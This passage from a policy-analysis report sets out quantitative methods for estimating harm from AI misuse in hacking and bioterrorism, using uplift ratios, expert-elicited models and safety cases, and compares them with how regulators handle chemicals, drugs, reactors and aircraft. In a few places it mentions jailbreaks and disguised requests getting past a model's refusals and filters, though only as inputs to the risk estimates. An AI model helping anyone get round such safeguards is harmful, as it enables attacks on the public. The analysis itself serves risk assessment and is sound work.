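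An uplift study would give a range for the risk ratio. If the range were 0.8 to 2.5, the estimate for the 20% case would run from −$0.8 million to +$6 million. A negative figure would mean that the model's bad advice makes attackers fail more often. If a developer reported only the central estimate of $2 million, readers would not see that the release might do no harm of this kind, or might do three times the central estimate.

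The same arithmetic can help a developer decide what to measure next. With the share held at 20%, raising the risk ratio from 0.8 to 2.5 increases the estimate by $6.8 million. With the risk ratio held at 1.5, raising the share from 1% to 80% increases it by $7.9 million. A developer with this much uncertainty about both might learn more from testing its safeguards than from paying for another uplift trial.

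The $8 million for the widest release is a yearly rate, so if someone else publishes an equivalent model after four months, the release adds $8 million × 4/12, or about $2.7 million in total.

### SaferAI's six steps

Real attacks have many steps, and nobody has run an uplift trial for each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, proposes filling the gaps with benchmark scores and expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to hacking.

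1. **Scenarios.** The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists allowed about 560 combinations, from which they chose nine, favouring attacks that were realistic, had happened before and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The nine range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states.
2. **Factors.** Each scenario uses the four factors in the formula above. The researchers broke the chance of success down into tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using a public catalogue of 14 tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario does.
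3. **Baseline.** They estimated each factor for attackers with no useful AI, drawing on incident reports and on data from police and security companies. A specialist then reviewed each scenario.
4. **Indicators.** They assigned a benchmark to each factor. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
5. **Expert mapping.** They asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest a model could solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers with that model. The experts answered for five tasks of increasing difficulty, discussed their answers and then revised them.
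6. **Simulation.** A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated range and combines the values into a yearly harm. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

The fifth step, which turns benchmark scores into estimates of harm, is the most important and the hardest to check. It is also slow. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors and required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

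Human experts therefore estimated AI's effects for only that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### What the hacking estimates show

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no useful AI. The increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists. The best models at that time solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both.

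AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors alone accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so a study that measured only success rates would have missed much of it.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell. The simulated specialists argued that current AI would slow attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to the specialists' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

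An invented example shows why this matters. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution with

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the baseline damage runs from $1 million to $21 million and is most likely $2 million, the mean is $5 million. If a simulated specialist lowers only the highest value, to $5 million, the mean drops by more than half, to $2.3 million, even though the most likely damage is still $2 million. Some of the apparent benefit of AI in those two scenarios may therefore come from how the simulated specialists expressed uncertainty.

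The researchers could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were combined, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same gap exists in the other scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low.

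The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark, however hard.

The estimates' assumptions are a larger difficulty for someone judging a particular release. The estimates compare attackers who have no useful AI with attackers who have unrestricted access to it, so e is 100% and the baseline excludes models already available. They also leave out any new defences. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions without further validation.

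### Measuring cost instead of success

Researchers at Google DeepMind have estimated how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks. With experts' help, they looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI lowers the cost of those steps.

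Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $6,000 to find a usable flaw and $500 to write phishing emails. A model that halves the cost of the emails saves the gang 2.5%, while one that halves the cost of finding the flaw saves 30%. With the 30% saving, the same budget pays for about 1.43 times as many attacks, or roughly seven a year instead of five. If every group in the worked example made that saving, expected harm would rise from $20 million to about $29 million, even if the success rate stayed at 2%. An uplift study that gave each participant one attempt would not detect this increase.

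SaferAI prefers probabilities because a cost estimate has to convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit. It accepts that cost may be a simpler way to think about uplift, and it considers cost when estimating the number of attempts. But a cheaper attack may also attract new groups, and the cost saving alone is not enough to estimate how many.

The 10% cutoff can also hide an improvement spread across many steps. An attack with 12 equally expensive steps would have no bottleneck by this definition, but a model that halved the cost of every step would halve the cost of the attack.

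### From a laboratory result to the risk of an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how a large uplift in the laboratory would affect the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. It assumes that a trial finds AI enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also assumes that AI helps such people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory.

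Righetti multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also handle the practical side of an attack without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

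| | Without the uplift (90% range) | With the uplift (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the report and estimated the annual chance of an epidemic. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

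The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to attempt an attack. In the baseline, 0.3 per million capable people with such a doctorate would try each year, compared with 0.03 per million of those with a science or engineering degree. With the uplift, Righetti doubles the rate for the degree holders to 0.06 per million. A laboratory trial could test the assumption about skill, but not these assumed rates of attempts.

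These figures assume an uplift that no published trial has found. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the 95% interval for the gain in completing the core tasks was about 7 percentage points, below Righetti's 10. The two are not strictly comparable, because Righetti imagines people spending three months on a complete procedure, while the trial's participants spent eight weeks on separate tasks.

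Righetti's figures also assume no new safeguards, so an analyst applying them to a release has to account for exposure. If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the people the model would otherwise help, the added chance of an epidemic would fall from about 0.85 percentage points a year to about 0.09. This assumes that the people who got past the safeguards were no more dangerous than those who were stopped.

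Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, make a similar calculation for worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. The worms they consider destroy or lock data. They suppose that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write, within three months, an exceptionally powerful attack that works against widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. They estimate that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

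In a survey of 17 to 21 security experts and superforecasters per round, the median chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled under this assumption. These estimates are for open weights without safeguards. The median respondent thought that keeping the model on a protected service or giving defenders a four-month head start would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

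The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Claude Mythos was much better at writing attacks than the models available when the survey began. They can't rule out that an unrestricted version of a model like Mythos would meet their condition.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For misuse, it can combine evidence about uplift and safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* attributes one such framework to Barrett and colleagues, who estimate overall risk from evidence about threats and about the safeguards on an API.

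A developer can build a simple version by working backwards through the earlier example. Suppose it wants to show that a release will add no more than $1 million a year in damage. To be cautious, it uses the top of the range for the risk ratio, 2.5. The added damage is then $20 million × e × (2.5 − 1), or $30 million × e, so the safeguards have to keep e below about 3.3%.

The uplift study supports the figure of 2.5, and testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards have to support the 3.3%. If someone later finds a jailbreak that raises the share to 20%, the added harm could reach $6 million and the argument fails. The developer has therefore stated in advance which finding should make it restrict access, whereas most safety frameworks leave this vague.

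A full safety case contains many smaller claims, which makes high confidence in the whole hard to reach. If the case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

The claims are also rarely independent. Unskilled testers may underestimate both what the model can do and how easily people can bypass its safeguards, which would make two parts of the argument wrong for the same reason.

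### Are the numbers too precise?

A critic could say that an estimate such as 0.15% a year implies more knowledge than anyone has. The problem is worst in biology. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a US policy organisation, said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make uplift hard to quantify, and that limits in data and evaluation make it hard to set a credible baseline.

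Halstead and Righetti reply that readers should treat their figures as guides to the order of magnitude, and that an explicit estimate is still better than intuition alone. Murray and colleagues add that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who disagree about whether a model will raise harm "significantly" may differ on the number of attackers, the attackers' success rate or what "significantly" means.

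The reply works better for comparisons than for totals, because some of the uncertainty cancels out. Suppose the number of criminal groups in the worked example could be from 100 to 400. With a 20% share and a risk ratio of 1.5, the release would add between $1 million and $4 million a year, but the increase would be 10% in every case.

Righetti's two ranges for the yearly chance of an epidemic overlap, but the uplift may still make a clear difference. Several of the same uncertain factors, such as the chance that a released virus spreads, enter both estimates, so the ratio between the two is less uncertain than either one. Someone who needs to know whether a model's release exceeds a fixed limit in deaths or dollars still has to work with the full range.

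### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the success probabilities for each step of an attack can give a badly wrong answer when success at one step is correlated with success at the others. If an attack has five steps and half of all gangs can manage each one, multiplying gives a success rate of about 3%. But if the same half can manage all five, the true rate is 50%.

SaferAI deals with this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. In the second case, the experts would answer 50% for the first step and 100% for the rest, and the product would be correct. However, SaferAI does not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although better odds would probably attract more of them.

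Uplift and exposure can also be related. In the worked example, 20% of attempts used the new model, and the calculation assumed that without it these attempts would have succeeded 2% of the time, like all the others. Suppose instead that the groups using the model, which are skilled enough to get past its safeguards, would have succeeded 6% of the time without it, and everyone else 1% of the time. The overall baseline is still 20 successes a year, but a risk ratio of 1.5 now adds six successes instead of two, and $6 million in harm instead of $2 million. An analyst can correct for this by calculating the harm separately for each type of group, if there is evidence about how the types differ.

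An error can also affect every scenario at once. If evaluators fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, all the estimates based on its scores will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that this possibility would be the largest source of uncertainty in a risk model that included it.

### Rare disasters

An average can depend heavily on very rare events. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 successful break-ins cost $0.5 million each and the other one costs $500 million. The average is about $1 million. With 20 successful break-ins a year, the large loss would occur about once in 50 years. An analyst with ten years of records would have an 82% chance of never having seen one, and would then estimate the average at half its true value.

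Epidemics have the same problem on a larger scale. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The 12,000 additional expected deaths a year are also an average, and the actual number would be zero in nearly every year and could very occasionally be in the millions.

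SaferAI says its method probably underestimates such risks because it asks experts how uncertain they are about the average, not how bad a single attack could be. It recommends modelling extreme events separately. Murray and colleagues say decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. In the break-in example, the release with a 20% share would raise the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from about 2.0% to 2.2%.

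Halstead and Righetti show how an analyst might study the extremes. They estimate that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti conclude that, with modest changes to the code, either attack could plausibly have caused about $100 billion in damage. This approach needs a past attack to modify, and SaferAI's choice of scenarios also favours attacks with precedents, so neither method is much help in assessing an entirely new kind of disaster.

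### Unvalidated expert guesses

The most serious objection is that nobody has checked whether experts can estimate these quantities. The Active Site trial gives some reason for doubt, because specialists and experienced forecasters predicted far more uplift than it found. Experts could also misjudge what a hacking benchmark implies for ransomware.

Agreement between experts is weak evidence that they are right. The reviewers whose estimates resembled Righetti's had seen his report, and Halstead and Righetti gave their respondents an earlier version of their own report. SaferAI acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

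To test one part of the process, SaferAI altered three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the set to a security expert without telling him about the changes. He objected to all three. This suggests that at least one reviewer was reading critically, but the test covered attacks without AI, which experts know from experience, and not the effects of a new model.

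Data on actual harm can provide a further check, but often a slow one. If the yearly chance of an epidemic attack is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%. If the yearly chance is 1.0%, the chance of ten years without one is still 90%. Ten years without an attack would therefore hardly help anyone choose between Righetti's two estimates.

Cybercrime is common enough that predictions about it can be tested sooner. One of SaferAI's models covers attacks in which a ransomware group both encrypts a victim's data and threatens to publish it. It predicts that the number of these attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks. Security companies should be able to see such a rise, but it would be hard to attribute to AI because criminals' methods and AI models are changing at the same time.

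SaferAI considers uplift studies a cleaner test and hopes to register its predictions before the results are known. A developer could do the same on a small scale before a release. Experts would predict the result of one uplift study, and the developer would check their accuracy before relying on their estimates for the steps that nobody can test.

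## How regulators link a hazard to a risk before harm occurs

Regulators of chemicals, medicines, reactors and aircraft also have to act on estimates that nobody can fully test in advance. Over decades, legislators, agencies and courts have worked out different rules for different products on what evidence is enough, who has to supply it and what a regulator may do when it is incomplete.

### Chemicals: four steps from hazard to risk

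The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, divides the assessment of a chemical into four steps:

1. **Hazard identification.** Can exposure to the chemical increase the incidence of a health condition, such as cancer?
2. **Dose-response assessment.** How does the incidence change with the dose?
3. **Exposure assessment.** Who comes into contact with the chemical, at what intensity, how often and for how long?
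4. **Risk characterisation.** How many cases should we expect under those conditions, and how uncertain is the answer?

The fourth step combines the second and third. In the simplest case,

extra cases = Σ n_d × r_d

where n_d is the number of people exposed at dose d and r_d is the added probability of illness at that dose. If 10,000 factory workers each face an added risk of 1 in 1,000, and a million neighbours each face 1 in 100,000, the expected total is 10 + 10 = 20 cases. A regulator who looked only at the workers would miss half of them.

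An agency can stop after the first of the four steps if it finds no harmful effect, or if it chooses to act without further analysis because of its policy or governing law. An AI developer that adds safeguards as soon as a model crosses a threshold is likewise acting without further analysis. The 1983 report also separates risk assessment from risk management, in which the agency weighs the estimated risk against costs and other considerations to decide what to do.

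Toxicologists look for hazards much as evaluators look for capabilities. In a standard animal test, one group gets the highest dose it can tolerate, a second gets half that dose and a third gets none. High doses make an effect easier to detect, as switching off safeguards and refining prompts does for a dangerous capability. But people usually encounter far lower doses, so estimating their risk requires extrapolating from the high-dose results.

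Suppose 10% of animals develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and people receive 1 unit. If the risk is proportional to the dose, it is 0.1% for people. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, it is 0.001%, and if the chemical is harmless below 5 units, it is zero. The test result is consistent with all three possibilities. More data only partly solve this problem. The largest study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, while agencies often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The National Academies concluded that assessors could not choose a curve by fit alone and also had to consider which curves made biological sense.

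Good studies of exposed people are the most convincing evidence that a chemical causes cancer, but most chemicals have none, and relying on such studies would mean waiting years for workers to fall ill before identifying a new carcinogen. Agencies therefore rely heavily on animal tests. They use quick laboratory tests for genetic damage mainly for screening, because a positive result is rarely if ever enough on its own to classify a chemical as a carcinogen. Capability benchmarks are similarly quick and cheap, but developers often use them for more than screening.

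### Glyphosate: two answers to two questions

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", a group that also includes red meat. IARC classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by how many cancers they cause.

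The following year, an expert panel run by the WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. The two statements are compatible, because a substance can cause cancer at some dose but not at the doses people eat.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether farmers and gardeners could keep using glyphosate. US pesticide law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has to supply safety studies. For effects other than cancer, EPA started with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in the relevant animal study, which was 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It divided that dose by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people, which gave a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram a day. EPA then compared this limit with estimates of what people consume and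 found that even young children, the most exposed group, were well below it. IARC didn't make this comparison because its classification doesn't depend on how much anyone consumes.

EPA also concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in humans, so its disagreement with IARC was partly about the hazard itself. IARC relied on publicly available research, including studies of the weedkillers as sold, while EPA gave more weight to studies that manufacturers had submitted. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside EPA's conclusions on human health, partly because the agency had not followed its own cancer guidelines. EPA withdrew its interim decision but said its scientific findings had not changed.

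A Critical rating for an AI model can be compatible with a finding that one release adds little risk, in the same way that the two WHO statements are compatible. But a developer can't use the distinction between hazard and risk to resolve every disagreement. If one laboratory finds that a model can plan a novel attack and another finds that it can't, they disagree about the hazard, and analyzing exposure won't reconcile their findings.

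### Assessing each use separately

A US court recently ruled on whether an agency may judge a chemical as a whole or must assess each use. According to Mondaq's *TSCA Upheaval*, in 2020 EPA assessed 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent found in products such as paint strippers. It found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them, assuming that workers wore suitable protective equipment. In 2022 it replaced these findings with a single one for the "whole chemical" and stopped taking protective equipment into account. A 2024 rule based on that finding phased out all but 13 uses.

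In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down both the finding and the rule. It held that the Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to judge each use separately, so the risks of some uses can't justify restrictions on all of them. It also held that EPA could not assume workers go without protective equipment where wearing it is common and foreseeable. The court added that the Act lets EPA regulate only as far as necessary to remove unreasonable risk, not all risk, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA*.

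The decision does not bind AI regulators, but its reasoning applies closely to AI. Each use of the solvent corresponds to a release configuration, and protective equipment corresponds to refusals, filters and monitoring. Under the court's reasoning, a test with safeguards off would not be enough to justify restricting a public service that has them on. Assessing each use separately need not be lenient, since EPA found an unreasonable risk in nearly nine out of ten uses in 2020.

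The comparison is weaker for open weights. A factory that buys methylene chloride for one purpose will mostly use it for that purpose, but people can freely move a downloaded model from one use to another and remove its protections. The whole-chemical approach therefore fits an open-weight release better.

### Significant risk: the Benzene decision

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much regulation an agency can justify by showing that a substance is hazardous. Benzene, a chemical used in motor fuels and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It therefore asked the public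 whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

The Court rejected the new limit. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find that workplaces posed a significant risk and that a change in practices could remove or reduce it. Three of them added that OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented such a risk. OSHA could not shift this burden to industry by presuming that every dose was dangerous.

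"More likely than not" applies to whether a significant risk exists, and the risk itself can be much smaller than an even chance that a given worker will fall ill. In the lead opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence that a release probably raises the yearly chance of a disaster by, say, one in a thousand, rather than evidence that the disaster will probably happen.

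The three justices also said that OSHA didn't have to wait for scientific certainty or for deaths, and that it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. This showed that the Court's requirement could be met, but workers had waited seven more years for the protection.

One study in the case shows why exposure data matter. It found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers exposed to benzene at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. The report OSHA received wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been no higher than 15 ppm, so the study seemed to show danger close to the existing limit of 10 ppm. With the error corrected, the study still showed that benzene causes leukaemia, but it was much weaker evidence about the risk at 10 ppm. A capability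 score can mislead in the same way if someone reports it without mentioning that the model's safeguards were off.

### Precaution: the Ethyl decision

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), four years before the Benzene case, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, took a more permissive view of regulation under a different law. The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this required proof that lead additives, considered on their own, caused actual harm, but the court upheld EPA's order to reduce the lead in petrol.

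The court disagreed on both points. To endanger means to threaten, so a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. A law about danger therefore allows a regulator to act before harm occurs. EPA had found a "significant risk of harm" to city dwellers, especially children, and the court accepted that as a sound reading of the law.

EPA had also concluded that it could hardly identify the exact amount of airborne lead that endangers health, because people absorb lead from several sources. An average adult took 20 to 30 micrograms a day into the bloodstream from food alone, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, its origin makes no difference. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air and were the easiest source to control. EPA could therefore consider how much lead petrol added to people's total exposure, and did not have to show that petrol alone would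 poison anyone.

Both decisions depended on whether there was a significant risk, although they are often contrasted as a choice between proof and precaution. EPA had reviewed conflicting studies and made a finding about identifiable people, whereas OSHA had relied on a presumption instead of making such a finding. The decisions differ in how strictly each court examined the agency's reasoning and in the wording of the two laws. In 1977 Congress made the Clean Air Act more precautionary by changing the wording to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

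Before banning an additive, EPA also had to find that the likely replacement would not be equally or more dangerous. This resembles comparing an AI model with what is already available. A regulator under such a rule would have to consider which model people would use instead before keeping one off the market.

Some laws require even less certainty. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rebuffs Challenge To EPA’s PFOA And PFOS Hazardous Substance Rule* describes an August 2026 decision about two long-lasting industrial chemicals. The law lets EPA designate substances that "may present substantial danger" if released. Industry groups argued that EPA's standard was too low because it accepted a mere possibility of harm. The court held that EPA doesn't have to prove that harm will occur, but the risk must be "both serious and real, not hypothesized". A lower standard is easier to justify here because the designation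 doesn't by itself make any company liable.

### Does it endanger, and does this source contribute?

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for new vehicles' emissions if those emissions "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that EPA can reasonably expect to threaten people's health or welfare. EPA has traditionally treated this as two findings, first that the pollution as a whole is dangerous and then that vehicles contribute to it. In 2009 EPA made both findings for greenhouse gases, and they became the basis for federal limits on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions.

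In February 2026 EPA withdrew the finding and repealed the limits. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), a summary of its legal reasons, argues that the Act gives it no power to address global climate change through vehicle standards, and that the standards could have no material effect on the climate. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) explains that EPA now merges the two findings. It asks whether new US vehicles' emissions are enough on their own to cause or contribute to the danger, and whether the benefits of regulating them justify the cost. EPA also argues that the old reading had no limit and could have required it to regulate water vapour.

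Kranz and her co-authors, who criticize the repeal, cite *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Court also said that agencies usually reduce massive problems bit by bit, and that US vehicles contribute meaningfully to greenhouse gas concentrations.

Health organisations, young people and a coalition of 24 states have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the court refused the young people's request to suspend the repeal while their case continues. The repeal therefore remained in force, but the court had not yet decided whether it was legal.

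The choice between one finding and two matters a great deal when harm comes from many sources. Suppose 50 AI models each account for 2% of the help that criminals get from AI. With two findings, a regulator could conclude that AI-assisted crime endangers the public and that each model contributes. If it had to find each model dangerous enough on its own, it might be unable to regulate any of them. But EPA's point about futility also applies here. If criminals would switch to the other 49 models, restricting one would achieve almost nothing, even though it contributes. A regulator with power over all 50 can answer that objection better than one deciding about a single launch, because it can restrict them all.

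### Drugs: testing for misuse by other people

Drug regulators come closest to the problem of AI misuse because they have to predict whether people will take a medicine in ways its maker never intended. When a new drug acts on the brain, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ask the manufacturer for a human abuse-potential study. The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs*, describes the usual design:

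1. Researchers recruit people who take similar drugs recreationally but are not dependent on them.
2. Each volunteer tries a known drug of abuse and a placebo without being told which is which. Those who can't tell the two apart, or don't like the real drug, leave the study.
3. The others receive a placebo, the known drug and several doses of the new one on separate occasions, in random order. The doses normally include some above the medical dose, because people who misuse a drug often take more.
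4. After each dose, they rate how much they like the effect, typically on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is neutral. Researchers compare the peak ratings.

If the average peaks were 52 for the placebo, 85 for a known opioid and 68 for the new drug, the new drug would appear to have some abuse potential, but less than the opioid. The opioid serves as a positive control. If volunteers rated it no higher than the placebo, the study would have failed, and a low rating for the new drug would not be evidence of low abuse potential.

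AI uplift studies generally have no positive control. So few people finished the core tasks in the Active Site laboratory trial that a reader can't tell whether any kind of help would have made a difference. A future trial could include a third group with an experienced human coach. If the coached group succeeded far more often than the control group and the group with the model didn't, the null result for the model would be much more convincing.

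How much volunteers like a drug doesn't establish how many people will abuse it or be harmed. The Controlled Substances Act therefore lists eight factors that the government has to consider before restricting a drug:

- its actual or relative potential for abuse
- the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effects
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- its history and current pattern of abuse
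- the scope, duration and significance of abuse
- the risk to public health
- how likely it is to cause dependence
- whether people can readily turn it into a substance that is already controlled

In the last factor, the law's term "immediate precursor" covers chemicals used to make a controlled drug. Evidence of actual abuse falls mainly under the fourth and fifth factors. For a drug already on sale, officials use surveys, calls to poison centres, admissions for addiction treatment and police seizures. For a new drug, they can check clinical trials for missing pills and reports of euphoria. Congress's 1970 report on the law also allowed for a new drug that acts so much like a known drug of abuse that people will probably abuse it too. Regulators can therefore act before a new drug has any record of abuse, but they need to compare it with a drug that has one.

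The manufacturer supplies the studies. The health department then makes a recommendation to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can restrict the drug only if there is substantial evidence of potential for abuse. In an emergency, the DEA can place a substance under the strictest controls for two years, and extend them for a third, after considering only the history of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The DEA must gather the rest of the evidence within that time or let the restriction lapse. A developer could set a similar time limit on precautionary safeguards, which currently have no fixed review date.

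Regulators also vary how strictly they control a drug. Drugs with an accepted medical use fall into one of four schedules, with tighter or looser rules on prescribing, storage and records. A regulator can therefore limit exposure without denying the drug to patients, much as a developer can reserve a model's hacking functions for vetted users.

Tests before sale can miss how people will respond to a safeguard. The manufacturer of Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, reformulated the pills to make them harder to crush and snort. Many users switched to injecting the drug, and investigators linked the injections to an HIV outbreak in Indiana. In 2017 the FDA asked the company to withdraw the product. An evaluator who tested only whether people could crush and snort the pills would have considered the new version an improvement.

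### Reactors and aircraft: adding up failures

Engineers can't wait for reactor meltdowns to learn how often they occur, so they use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the frequency from smaller failures. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

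Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the reactor's core is damaged only if both emergency pumps then fail. If each pump fails once in 100 attempts, independently, the yearly frequency of core damage by this route is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But suppose 10% of pump failures have a shared cause, such as a flood, that disables both. Both pumps then fail together about once in 900 attempts instead of once in 10,000, and core damage becomes roughly eleven times as frequent. At Fukushima in 2011 a tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators together. An AI model's refusals and the filters around it can also share a weakness, if a single way of disguising a request gets past both.

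The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark. If 94 reactors all ran at exactly that level, the country could expect core damage at one of them about every 106 years. An operator that wants to change an approved plant has to supply the risk analysis. Under the NRC's guidance, an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year counts as very small. An increase between that and 1 in 100,000 is acceptable only if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000, and the NRC doesn't normally consider larger increases.

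AI developers haven't solved the problem of small increases in risk adding up. The NRC addresses it by limiting both each increase and the total, so a long series of small increases eventually reaches the ceiling. The operator must also keep several independent layers of protection in case the calculation has missed something.

Aviation regulators set a stricter limit. A failure that would destroy an airliner has to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from experience. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic faults, the share for each one is

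(1 in 1 million) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

Nobody can confirm that by flying, because the rule used earlier for clean test runs would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 300,000 years for one aircraft in constant flight. Manufacturers, who bear the burden of proof, instead combine data on parts that have failed many times. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

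The method is weaker for software and people. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so regulators generally don't accept a failure rate for programming errors. Instead, they require more rigorous development and testing where an error would be more serious. For people, manufacturers make assumptions about how they will act. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly if an automated system on the 737 MAX wrongly pushed the nose down. The assumption proved wrong in two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI agent presents both difficulties because nobody can list its software errors in advance, and its safety may depend on how quickly a user notices them.

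### Where the analogies fail

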